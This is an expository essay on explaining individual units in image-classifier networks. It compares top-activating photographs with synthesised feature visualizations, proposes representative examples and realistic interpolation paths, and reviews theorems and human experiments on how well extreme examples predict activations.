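# Explaining a neural unit with representative examples and interpolations instead of isolated extremes

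## How are neural units explained with examples, and what would a representative explanation add?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by computing many intermediate values. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those values track. One of their oldest methods is explanation by example, which means finding the inputs that activate one part of the network most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Neuroscientists used this approach earlier. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) recount in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

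Example-based explanations of a neural unit usually show only the few inputs that produce its strongest responses. A proposed alternative is to show many realistic inputs from across the unit's whole range of responses, along with how the response changes as one realistic input gradually turns into another. Most of the relevant work is on image classifiers.

### Units and their activations

A unit is the part of the network under study, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that "unit" has two meanings in the literature. In a fully connected layer, it means a single neuron, which computes ReLU(w·x + b), a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, with any negative result set to zero. In a convolutional layer, it means a channel, which applies the same small filter at every position in the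 image and produces a grid of numbers. Researchers have to reduce this grid to one number, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, do so by averaging over all positions. That choice affects which images rank highest, because under averaging a faint texture that fills the frame can produce a higher activation than a perfect match in one corner.

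Researchers also study units that they build after the network has finished training. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations, a long vector a, as a sum of a few directions:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d are the same for every input, while the coefficients f vary. Training pushes nearly all the coefficients to zero for any given input. Each coefficient is a sparse autoencoder feature. Like a neuron, it has an activation for every input, so the same explanation methods apply to it.

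For a typical unit, most images in a large photo collection give an activation at or near zero, a smaller number give a moderate one, and a few give values far above the rest. In a collection of 50,000 images, the nine with the highest activations make up only about one in every 5,500. Because the activations are so skewed, the middle of the activation range can be far from the middle of the ranking. An image that reaches half of the maximum activation may rank above 99% of the collection, while the image in the middle of the ranking may give no activation at all.

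High activations need not have a single meaning either. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) examined GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. One channel responded to many kinds of ball, which look different but form one coherent idea. Another responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call a unit like the cat-and-car channel polysemantic, and sparse autoencoders are largely an attempt to separate such mixtures. A short list of top images can easily hide the mixture, because if cats score slightly higher than cars, they may fill the whole list.

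### Ranking a dataset

The simplest explanation requires only the network and a set of images. The researcher runs every image through the network, records the unit's activation, ranks the images by activation and shows the highest-ranked few. Nine is a common number, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Some researchers also show the lowest-ranked images for contrast.

The method has the great advantage of using real images, but Nguyen and colleagues list several drawbacks. Ranking the images requires testing every unit on a large collection (to save computation, Zimmermann and colleagues searched only about half of the ImageNet training set for their experiment). The collection may lack the most informative images. A photograph also contains many things, so if a picture of a bird on a branch activates the unit, the cause could be the bird or the branch. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,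 a 2025 overview of the field, similarly says that top examples give only correlational evidence about why a unit activates. Most important for what follows, the top nine images may all come from one of the several types of input that the unit responds to, with no sign that the other types exist.

### Synthesising an image

The other standard method, feature visualization, makes an image to order. It treats the unit's activation a(x) as a quantity to maximise over all possible images x. Starting from random noise, the computer works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

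x ← x + ε ∂a(x)/∂x

Here ε is the step size. This is gradient ascent on the image with the network's weights held fixed, whereas training uses gradient descent to change the weights.

Left to itself, the procedure produces rubbish. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of a classifier called CaffeNet and looks to a person like coloured static. The usual remedy is a penalty R(x) that grows as the image becomes less natural, so that each step now trades the two off:

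x ← x + ε₁ ∂a(x)/∂x − ε₂ ∂R(x)/∂x

Olah and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. The first suppresses fine-grained noise by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at each step, but this also discourages genuine edges. The second jitters, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The third constrains the image most strongly, using a learned model of what images look like. In one version, a generator network turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels. The results look far more like photographs, but it is hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator.

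Researchers are still moving the method towards real images. *VITAL* (2025) selects reference images from the ImageNet training set, then optimises a random starting image until the distribution of its features at several layers of the network matches theirs.

Olah and colleagues argue that optimised images are useful even when real images are available, because optimisation separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. For example, a dataset of dogs will almost always show dog eyes inside dog faces, but an optimiser can draw the eyes alone. The argument is reasonable, but when Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested both methods with people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, the real images helped more.

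Geirhos and colleagues observe that synthesised images, or feature visualizations, usually activate a unit substantially more than real images do. The image meant to summarise the unit therefore typically shows a level of activation that no photograph reaches. The gap was smaller in a network trained to resist adversarial images, and for some of its units a few real photographs produced slightly higher activations than the synthesised images.

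A channel described by Olah and colleagues shows how a single extreme example can mislead. The ordinary visualization showed two eyes under downward-curving edges, and a reasonable viewer would have concluded that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images together, adding a term that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. Fur texture now seemed a better description, and real images broadly confirmed it. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture were similar enough to dog fur to activate the channel.

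### The proposal

An isolated explanation shows a few separate inputs, usually extreme ones. A representative explanation is meant to reflect the range and variety of what the unit responds to. It should include many realistic inputs from the whole activation range and show how the activation changes along realistic transitions between inputs.

In an invented example, a channel responds to dog faces. Its isolated explanation consists of nine close-up photographs of long-haired dogs looking into the camera, plus a synthesised image full of snouts and dark eyes. The photographs fit "a pair of dark eyes", "a wet nose" or "long fur around a dark centre" just as well as they fit "dog faces", the label a viewer would probably choose. They also don't show how strongly the channel responds to a fox, which might produce 5% of the activation that a dog does, or 80%.

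Adding images with lower activations changes the label from "dog faces" to something like "two eyes and a muzzle, seen from the front, with or without a dog". The images just below the top show short-haired dogs and a wolf, so long fur cannot be essential. A lower activation band, such as the 85th to 95th percentiles, contains foxes, a teddy bear and a child in a furry hood. Images around the median show boats and kitchens, while those near zero include several dogs photographed from the side. These side views are perhaps the most useful, because a viewer who had seen only the top nine images would have predicted high activations for them.

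These extra photographs still differ in many ways. The wolf and the spaniel have different muzzles, but also different backgrounds, poses and lighting. The second part of the proposal addresses this by constructing an image path between two photographs, such as a dog facing the camera and a cat in the same position. The path might have twenty images, each slightly more cat-like than the last and each believable as a photograph. If x(s) is the image at position s, with s running from 0 at the dog to 1 at the cat, then plotting a(x(s)) against s gives the unit's response curve along that path.

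The shape of the curve carries information that the two endpoints lack. If the activation stays high for the first twelve images and then drops sharply over the next two, just as the muzzle shortens, the muzzle is the most likely cause. A steady decline from dog to cat would fit a channel that adds up many small cues. If the curve rose in the middle, above both ends, the channel would respond more strongly to something that neither starting photograph contained. One curve isn't enough to confirm any of these explanations, because ears, eyes and fur change along the same path, and a different path between the same two animals might change them in a different order.

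Interpolated images should be realistic because the explanation is meant to describe how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. The simplest way to interpolate between two photographs is to fade one into the other pixel by pixel, but the halfway image is a double exposure that might show four ears and two noses. The unit's activation for such an image may have little to do with its activation for ordinary photographs.

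Viewers can absorb nine similar pictures in a few seconds, but a representative explanation with fifty varied pictures and a set of curves takes more time and effort. The extra effort is worthwhile only if mid-range activations reflect something about the input that a person can recognise.

### Where the idea comes from

Erhan and colleagues introduced feature visualization in a 2009 paper, which Geirhos and colleagues quote. They suggested that the pattern that maximises a unit's activation might be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", but warned that units in higher layers might have no simple representation at all. Later users were often less careful. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos listed the belief that the visualization is representative of the neuron's behaviour among the misleading assumptions that such pictures encourage.

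Olah and colleagues largely anticipate the first half of the proposal. In discussing the limits of optimisation, they point out that a dataset lets researchers look across "a whole spectrum of activations", and they show one for a channel in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. It runs from a synthesised image for the lowest activation, through four groups of real images (minimum, slightly negative, slightly positive and maximum), to a synthesised image for the highest. The scale includes negative values, which a ReLU would set to zero. They present this spectrum as an advantage of real images over synthesised ones, but do not test whether the middle groups help anyone.

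Borowski and colleagues report the criticism that synthesised images show only extreme features and may miss others that produce, for example, 70% of the maximal activation. The criticism also applies to top-ranked photographs. Because activations tend to be skewed, an input at 70% of the maximum can still be very rare, so a search for such features has to cover the upper range, where there are few inputs, as well as the bottom, where there are many. In their own experiment, Borowski and colleagues used extreme images both as the explanation and as the test. For future work they planned test images with more similar activations, which would have made the test harder but left the explanation as extreme as before.

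A year later, Zimmermann and colleagues put the objection in mathematical terms, noting that you generally need more than a function's extrema to describe it completely. Geirhos and colleagues have since proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, its extremes cannot guarantee correct predictions for other inputs.

The origin of the proposal's second half, interpolation, is less certain. Olah and colleagues did publish interpolations, but theirs run between two units. They optimise a row of synthetic images, each for a different weighted mixture of the two activations, starting with all of the first unit, then three quarters of the first and one quarter of the second, and ending with all of the second. An image path instead varies a realistic input and records a single unit's activation, so it describes how that unit behaves rather than how two units combine.

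It is unclear who first proposed using such paths to explain a unit. The idea does not appear in the main text of either Tübingen experiment. Geirhos and colleagues did something similar when they followed single units along the route that gradient ascent takes from a real photograph to a synthesised image. But they used the route's straightness to measure how simple the unit is, and the route leads away from realistic images.

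## Can extreme examples, or a path between them, determine what a unit does?

Suppose someone knows exactly which inputs give a unit its lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for most kinds of function, this person still can't guarantee predictions for other inputs that are better than a trivial guess. A path between the two extremes gives more information, but in a deep network the resulting guarantee barely extends beyond the path.

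### The extremes as an explanation

In this theory, an input is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel brightnesses. A unit is a function f that assigns each input an activation, also between 0 and 1. The explanation consists of the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, f_min and f_max. Real methods provide less information, because gradient ascent only approximates the true maximum, and the photograph with the highest activation in a dataset is only the highest among the photographs in that dataset.

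Understanding the unit means predicting f(x) for a new input x. Geirhos and colleagues call any method the viewer uses to turn the explanation into predictions a decoder, whether it is an algorithm or a person's intuition. They score a decoder by its largest error over all possible inputs.

One decoder ignores the two images and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Every activation lies between the minimum and the maximum, so for any function this prediction is off by at most half the range (Proposition 1).

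Theorem 1 shows that for many classes of function, no decoder can guarantee an error below half the unit's range. For any decoder and any unit, some unit of the same class has the same explanation, and the decoder misses its activation by at least half the range for some input. The proof uses two units that each take a single number as input. As that number moves from the lowest-activation input to the highest, the first unit stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs to its maximum. The second climbs to its maximum during the first half and stays there. Their explanations are identical, so the decoder has to make the same predictions for both. At the halfway point the first unit is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum, so any prediction misses at least one of them by at least half the range.

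Theorem 2 covers a much easier task, in which the viewer only has to say whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The viewer still can't do this reliably for the same two units, because their correct answers at the halfway point are opposite.

Both units are monotonic, meaning that their output never falls as the input rises, and piecewise affine, meaning that their graphs consist of straight segments. A large enough neural network can compute either one exactly, and each is the ideal fit to some set of training data. Because the units share all these properties, knowing them doesn't help tell the two apart. Geirhos and colleagues analyze ten classes of function, which the table groups by result.

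| What the viewer knows about the unit | Error that no decoder can rule out, as a share of the range | Can the viewer tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network, trained or untrained | 1/2 | No |
| It is piecewise affine, or monotonic | 1/2 | No |
| It is convex | At least 1/4 | No |
| It changes by at most L per unit of distance | 1/2, unless L is small | Only if L is small |
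| It is affine, with two or more inputs | 1/2 in the worst case | No |
| It is affine, with one input | 0 | Yes |
| It is constant | 0 | Yes |

A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph. This excludes the unit that climbs early, so the unavoidable error falls to a quarter. If the rate of change has a known limit L, the theorem still holds when L allows the unit to cross its whole range within half the distance between its extremes, because both units in the proof then satisfy the limit. With a smaller L, the activation has to climb more steadily, so the extremes begin to constrain the values between them. An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, so two points determine it.

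Adding a few more top images doesn't change the result. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly, even close to those peaks. The argument therefore applies to top-ranked photographs as well as synthesised images.

A decoder may be exactly right about one unit, but the same explanation also fits another unit that the decoder gets badly wrong. The viewer cannot tell from the explanation which of the two is in the network.

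### A unit with two inputs

The affine case is simple enough to work out in full. Take a unit with two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, with 0 < a < 1

For example, let x₁ measure how much fur an image shows and x₂ how clearly it shows a pair of eyes. Explaining this unit then means finding a, its weight on fur, which also determines its weight on eyes, 1 − a.

Both weights are positive, so the activation is lowest when both inputs are 0 and highest when both are 1:

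f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = a + (1 − a) = 1

This is true for every a. A unit that responds almost entirely to fur (a = 0.9) and one that responds almost entirely to eyes (a = 0.1) have the same extreme inputs and the same extreme activations.

Now add the straight path between the extremes. At position t along it, both inputs equal t, so

f(t, t) = a·t + (1 − a)·t = t

The weight a cancels along the path, so every unit in the family has the same response curve, a straight line from 0 to 1. Even a thousand samples from the path give no information about a. One input off the path is enough to determine it, because f(1, 0) = a. For an image with fur and no eyes, the first unit's response is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

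The function equals x₂ + a·(x₁ − x₂), so the ambiguity from the unknown weight a is proportional to the gap between the two inputs. This gap is zero everywhere on the path and largest at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (0.8, 0.3), the fur unit gives 0.75 and the eye unit gives 0.35. These values are on opposite sides of the midpoint, so even the easier question in Theorem 2 has no reliable answer there.

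The straight path does not determine a because fur and eyes increase together along it. A bent path with the same ends, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), would work because the activation rises by a on the first leg and by 1 − a on the second. The problem grows with the number of inputs. If a unit has n positive weights that sum to 1, its activation along the straight diagonal is still t, and finding all the weights takes n − 1 further measurements, each in a new direction.

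The example also shows a small error in the original proof. Geirhos and colleagues treat a minimum at (0, 0) as a case in which the viewer can recover an affine unit exactly, but this is false when the maximum is at (1, 1). Their own counterexample has its extremes at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and reversing one input turns it into the example above. Their theorem is still true, but it could cover more units than their proof implies.

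### What a sampled path guarantees

For units that aren't affine, a path can offer a guarantee only if something limits how quickly the activation can change. The usual condition is that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between them. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous, and the smallest L that works is its Lipschitz constant.

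Sample the path at images spaced a distance d apart, including both ends. Every point on the path then lies within d/2 of a sampled image. If the viewer predicts the activation of the nearest sample, the error on the path is at most L·d/2. An input at distance r from the path is at most r + d/2 from a sample, so the error there is at most

L·(r + d/2) = L·d/2 + L·r

Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 1, L is 2, and the samples are 0.05 apart. Predictions on the path are then within 0.05 of the true activation. The error bound rises to 0.25 at a distance of 0.1 from the path and to 0.5 at a distance of 0.225, where it is no better than the bound from always guessing 0.5. Closer sampling reduces only the part of the bound that depends on sample spacing, not the part that grows with distance from the path.

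A better decoder cannot improve on this in general. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of what a limited number of measurements can reveal about a function, explains why using a "fooling function". Suppose two units both have an activation of 0.5 at every sampled image. As distance from the nearest sample increases, one unit's activation rises at the maximum rate L and the other's falls at the same rate. The measurements are identical for both units, so any prediction for an input between or beside the samples is wrong for at least one unit by at least L times the distance to the nearest sample. This worst case arises when the measurements are flat. A flat response curve therefore constrains the unit's activation in the surrounding neighbourhood least, even though it can look like evidence that the unit ignores everything there.

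### Large L and many inputs

Deep networks are a poor fit for this guarantee, partly because L can be enormous. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that when layers are applied one after another, the constant for the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants. Fifty layers that each at most double a difference could together multiply it by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The true constant may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for a large network.

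Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded the Lipschitz constant of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They got an upper bound by multiplying across layers and a lower bound from the fastest rate of change at 200,000 ImageNet photographs. The upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. A guarantee requires the upper bound, which is so large that the formula gives no useful information about inputs even very close to the path.

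The lower bound is probably closer to how the network behaves around ordinary images. In a smaller network, ResNet18, Khromov and Singh blended the photographs with the highest rates, and the distribution of rates rose by less than a factor of two. The lower bound is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it describes the network's whole output instead of one hidden unit, and it cannot exclude a sudden jump between the measured images.

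A separate problem is that small differences across many inputs add up to a large distance. Each image these classifiers use contains 150,528 numbers. If two images differ by just 0.1 in each number, the distance between them is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. For a path to beat the midpoint guess at that distance, the activation must change by no more than about 1.3% of its range per unit of distance. Adversarial images, in which tiny pixel changes alter a classifier's answer, show that the outputs of ordinary networks can change much faster than that in some directions.

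Sampling the whole space instead of a path is also impractical when there are many inputs. If we know only L about a function of n inputs, halving the worst-case error takes about 2ⁿ times as many samples, which means 4 times as many for two inputs and 1,024 times as many for ten. Krieg and Ullrich describe this as the curse of dimensionality, and smoothness alone does not remove it. Even for functions whose derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1, guaranteeing an error below 1 takes at least 2ⁿᐟ² samples when n is even.

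According to Krieg and Ullrich, knowing a function's structure usually helps more, for example that it is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few variables. A unit that depended on a handful of visual properties would have such structure. One could then measure distance by properties such as fur and eyes instead of pixels, and a few well-chosen paths might cover most of what matters. The latent space of a generative model, where one can build realistic paths, offers roughly such coordinates. Someone would still have to show that the unit changes slowly in those coordinates and depends on little else.

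### Natural images inside the network

The theorems take the extreme input as given, whatever it looks like. A synthesised image raises another doubt, because it might activate the unit for reasons that don't apply to any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit corresponds to a known class such as "cat". If a synthesised cat explains how the network recognises real cats, the synthesised and real cats should activate similar units in the earlier layers.

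They chose ten classes at random and made ten feature visualizations for each. At every layer they computed a rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images, which is high when the same units are relatively active for both. They then rescaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes. (Comparing every pair in the ImageNet validation set would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample.)

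The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In the layers with scores near 0, the activations for a synthesised cat were no more similar to those for a photograph of a cat than the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. Earlier researchers described some of these early and middle layers as responding to object parts, so differences in fine texture alone don't explain the gap.

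A reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar image might fail the same check. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one with no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result. The test covered only one visualization method and one network, and other combinations may do better.

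*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts gradient ascent from a photograph instead of random noise, and penalises changes to the activations in an earlier layer. For class outputs, the resulting images correlated with photographs of the class even more closely than those photographs correlated with one another. The penalty directly encourages some of that similarity, so the method's design accounts for part of the result. Still, the result suggests that the problem with the older images is how much they differ from photographs, and that image paths that leave the range of natural images could have the same problem.

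Top-ranked photographs pass the check automatically because they are natural images, but passing doesn't prove that an image explains the unit well. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass the check but mislead the viewer into thinking that the unit responds to cows.

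Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can manipulate its visualizations while leaving its behaviour on natural images almost unchanged. On a conference poster about the work, they recommend using such visualizations to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but advise against using them to confirm hypotheses.

### Do trained networks escape the theorems?

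Geirhos and colleagues themselves discuss a good reply to the theorems. The results concern the worst unit in a class and the worst input for that unit, whereas researchers study units in networks trained on photographs and mostly want to predict their activations for other photographs. If training rarely produces pairs of units with the same extremes but different behaviour, extreme examples could be informative in practice.

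Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so training could plausibly produce them. How often it does is unknown, and they expect that finding out would require a much better theory of what training produces. They see no conflict between their counterexamples and experiments in which people use extreme images to predict activations better than chance. People's intuitions may happen to fit the units in those experiments, but nobody has a way to know beforehand whether they will fit another unit.

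*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) presents a proof that an explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, although an explanation of a limited region of inputs can be simpler and still accurate there. The reply therefore depends on whether the errors fall on photographs that people care about.

Researchers can easily estimate a decoder's average error in predicting a unit's activation, even though reconstructing a function of 150,528 inputs is hopeless. Krieg and Ullrich note that the typical error of an average from m random samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, however many inputs the function has. With 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that the estimate of a fixed decoder's average error is off by at most about 4% of the activation range. But a decoder that always predicts zero can have a low average error, because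 most photographs barely activate a typical unit. A fair test would therefore report the error separately for each activation band and compare it with what someone could achieve without the explanation.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove guarantees of this kind, about averages over images, for verbal labels. They treat labelling a unit as machine learning in reverse, because it searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches a fixed unit, whereas training searches for a network that matches a given human concept. If the test images are a random sample and the list is finite, the match measured on the sample will be close to the true match for every concept at once. With 10,000 images and 1,000 concepts, their formula puts measured accuracy (the share of images where the unit is active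 and the concept is present, or neither) within 2.3 percentage points of true accuracy, at 95% confidence. The label that scores highest on the sample is then within 4.6 points of the truly best label on the list.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for rare concepts. In one simulation, a unit is active for 5% of images and a concept appears in 0.1%. The two agree on about 95% of images, almost entirely because the unit is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent, yet the concept appears in fewer than 2% of the images that activate the unit. A stricter measure, based on how well the unit ranks images with the concept above images without it, would have a margin of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the same 10,000 images. More examples of the rare concept would narrow that margin. The proof still supports one part of the case for representative explanations, because it requires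 a random sample of images and a set of extremes isn't a random sample.

Researchers could test the reply most directly by searching trained networks for units whose extreme images are nearly the same, then comparing those units' activations across thousands of ordinary photographs. Close agreement, in units chosen at random and in networks trained separately, would be good evidence that training avoids the cases in the theorems. Frequent disagreement would show that the counterexamples occur in practice.

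It would also help to know in advance whether a unit's extremes describe it well. The theory predicts that simpler functions should be easier to explain. Geirhos and colleagues used the gradient-ascent routes mentioned earlier to test this on 84 units with scores for how well people could interpret them. Units with straighter first steps were somewhat easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of the turns and the score. The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and the distance of the whole route from a straight line had a correlation of only 0.02 with the score.

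## How well do extreme examples help people predict a unit's activation?

Extreme examples cannot guarantee correct predictions about every possible unit, but they might still help people make good guesses about units in trained networks. Researchers in Tübingen measured how much such examples help in three linked experiments between 2020 and 2023. People did well when the test images were almost as extreme as those in the explanation, but their accuracy fell sharply when the test images had milder activations.

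### The reference-and-query task

Borowski and colleagues designed the task that the later experiments build on. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other side, nine that produce its lowest activations. Two photographs, the query images, appear in the centre, one from near the top of the unit's activation range and one from near the bottom. The participant has to pick the one with the higher activation and rate their confidence, and learns after each choice whether it was right. The researchers told people without a technical background that a computer program had "favorite images", and asked which of the two photographs would be another favourite.

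Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a score can look more impressive than it is. If a participant either knows the answer or guesses on each trial, an accuracy of p means they know the answer in a fraction 2p − 1 of the trials. An accuracy of 75% would then mean knowing the answer in half of them.

Borowski and colleagues made the task easy because they wanted to find the most that such explanations could achieve. For each channel they tested in Inception V1, they ranked the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set by activation. The high-activation query image always came from ranks 91 to 110, and the low-activation one from the bottom 20, so participants never had to judge a photograph from the remaining 99% or more of the ranking. The researchers also measured activations before the ReLU, which would have set all negative activations to zero and left the bottom photographs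 tied with thousands of others.

### Photographs and synthesised images as references

Experiment I had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. Experiment II had 23 participants, 13 of whom were not familiar with these networks, and covered 80 channels, possibly including some from Experiment I. It also varied the number of reference images and whether participants saw images from the low end of the activation range.

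| Experiment | Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthesised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nine highest and nine lowest | 92% | 82% |
| II | Nine highest and nine lowest | 91% | 72% |
| II | One highest | 73% | 64% |

The figure in the abstract for the single synthesised image is 65%. Without any reference images, participants in Experiment I were close to chance, so the query photographs alone did not reveal the answer. Participants were also more confident with photographs as references than with synthesised images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

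Accuracy with photographs was almost the same in both experiments, but accuracy with synthesised images differed by ten percentage points under the same display. The experiments used different channels and participants, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the difference, since experts and lay participants in Experiment II performed about equally well.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the query images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural inputs are the right test because researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on them. That is a convincing reason to use natural query images, but it leaves open how much of the advantage came from the query images also being extreme. A photograph ranked 100th out of 50,000 may look very much like those ranked in the top 90, and a participant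 can match them without forming any idea of what the unit responds to.

The synthesised images also produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did, so Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once the activation matched that of the top photographs. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so stopping early does not produce a realistic mild example.

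Showing participants eighteen reference photographs instead of one raised their accuracy from 73% to 91%. If we assume they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 46% of trials with one photograph and 82% with eighteen. The larger display had more images and also included the low end of the unit's range, and Borowski and colleagues report that both changes tended to help. Some participants said the low images let them work by elimination, because if one query photograph clearly belonged with the low references, the other had to be the answer. This has some bearing on representative explanations, since showing a second part of the range helped, although that part was another extreme.

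The results for individual channels are less encouraging for the proposal. Channels were easy when the references shared an obvious object part or shape. They tended to be hard when the references were diverse, or when one query image had something in common with both the high and the low references. For one of the hardest channels, only four of ten participants chose correctly with photographs as references, but nine did with synthesised images. A representative explanation is more diverse by design, so it could make some units harder to understand even though it describes them more accurately.

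### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

A participant who sees nine birds can pick the bird from two very different photographs without knowing whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Olah and colleagues had argued that synthesised images better isolate the cause of a unit's activation, and in 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could use these images to predict the effect of an intervention.

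The researchers took a photograph with a very high activation and made two copies. They covered a different region of each copy with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the picture. They chose one position to reduce the activation as much as possible and the other to leave it as high as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Since both copies came from the same photograph, overall resemblance to the references helped little.

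Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference:

- nine synthesised images
- nine top photographs
- five top photographs and four synthesised images
- top photographs in which everything but the most important region was blurred
- no references

The group without references was 60% accurate. The other four groups were between 66% and 67% accurate, with no significant difference between them. (The abstract gives 68% for synthesised images, but the results section gives 67%.) Assuming participants either knew an answer or guessed, references raised the share of known answers from about 20% to 34%. The two first authors took the test too and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so carelessness or confusion about the instructions can't explain much of the low accuracy.

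The best group did only about four percentage points better than simple rules that ignored the unit and required no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform region.

The result weakens the argument that synthesised images are especially good at showing people what causes a unit to activate, because participants did just as well with top photographs, even though these show feathers, beaks and sky together. It also suggests that participants in the original task relied heavily on overall resemblance, since accuracy with photographs was much lower once resemblance stopped helping. The comparison is imperfect because the occlusion task also left out the nine lowest-activating images and gave no feedback during the main trials.

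People tended to be more accurate when the two copies differed more in activation, and this trend was clearer in one type of layer than in the other. This fits with people having a rough idea of what the unit responds to, which is enough to judge large differences but not small ones. The same effect complicates the next experiment.

### Nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task on a much larger scale to test whether units had become easier to understand as networks and datasets grew. Their nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web.

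The experiment covered 767 units and produced more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. The analysis used the 76,000 responses that remained after exclusions, mainly for failing attention checks, answering too fast or taking part more than once. Each unit received about 30 responses.

People were around 80% accurate for every network when they had photographs as references. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and two of the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were somewhat harder. Photographs led to more accurate predictions than synthesised images in all seven networks where the researchers used both. Synthesised images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial images than for its ordinary counterpart, but still much less well than photographs.

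With photographs, people who rated themselves as confident were more often right in almost all the networks, but with synthesised images this held for two networks at most. This makes synthesised images risky in practice, because someone using them to study a unit can't rely much on their own confidence to judge whether they are right.

### Extreme references and milder query images

All these accuracies come from query images near the ends of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested milder query images, with the same extreme references, on ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the 400 million web images. The stronger query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version of the task, the 95th in the hard version and the 85th in the very hard version. The weaker query image seems to have come from the corresponding low percentile,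 since the researchers' plots also mark the 5th and 15th percentiles.

Accuracy dropped steeply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. With synthesised references, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th, and the researchers did not test those images at harder levels. They plot these accuracies without printing the numbers. Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units were the same across difficulty levels, but accuracy fell just as clearly for those 63 alone.

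Scores on the easy task also didn't reliably predict which units people would still understand in the harder versions. Some units with high scores at the extremes lost much of their advantage, while others kept it. Some of this change in ranking must be due to chance, because with 30 responses and a true accuracy of 80%, a unit's measured score has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

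Zimmermann and colleagues describe the first step as making the task only slightly harder. The step is small in percentiles, but it skips about 12,600 photographs in the ranking. The easy query images came from around ranks 181 to 200 in a training set of about 1.28 million photographs, and an image at the 99th percentile ranks around 12,800th. The participants' difficulty therefore begins well inside the top 1%, among photographs that most people would still call strong examples of whatever the unit responds to.

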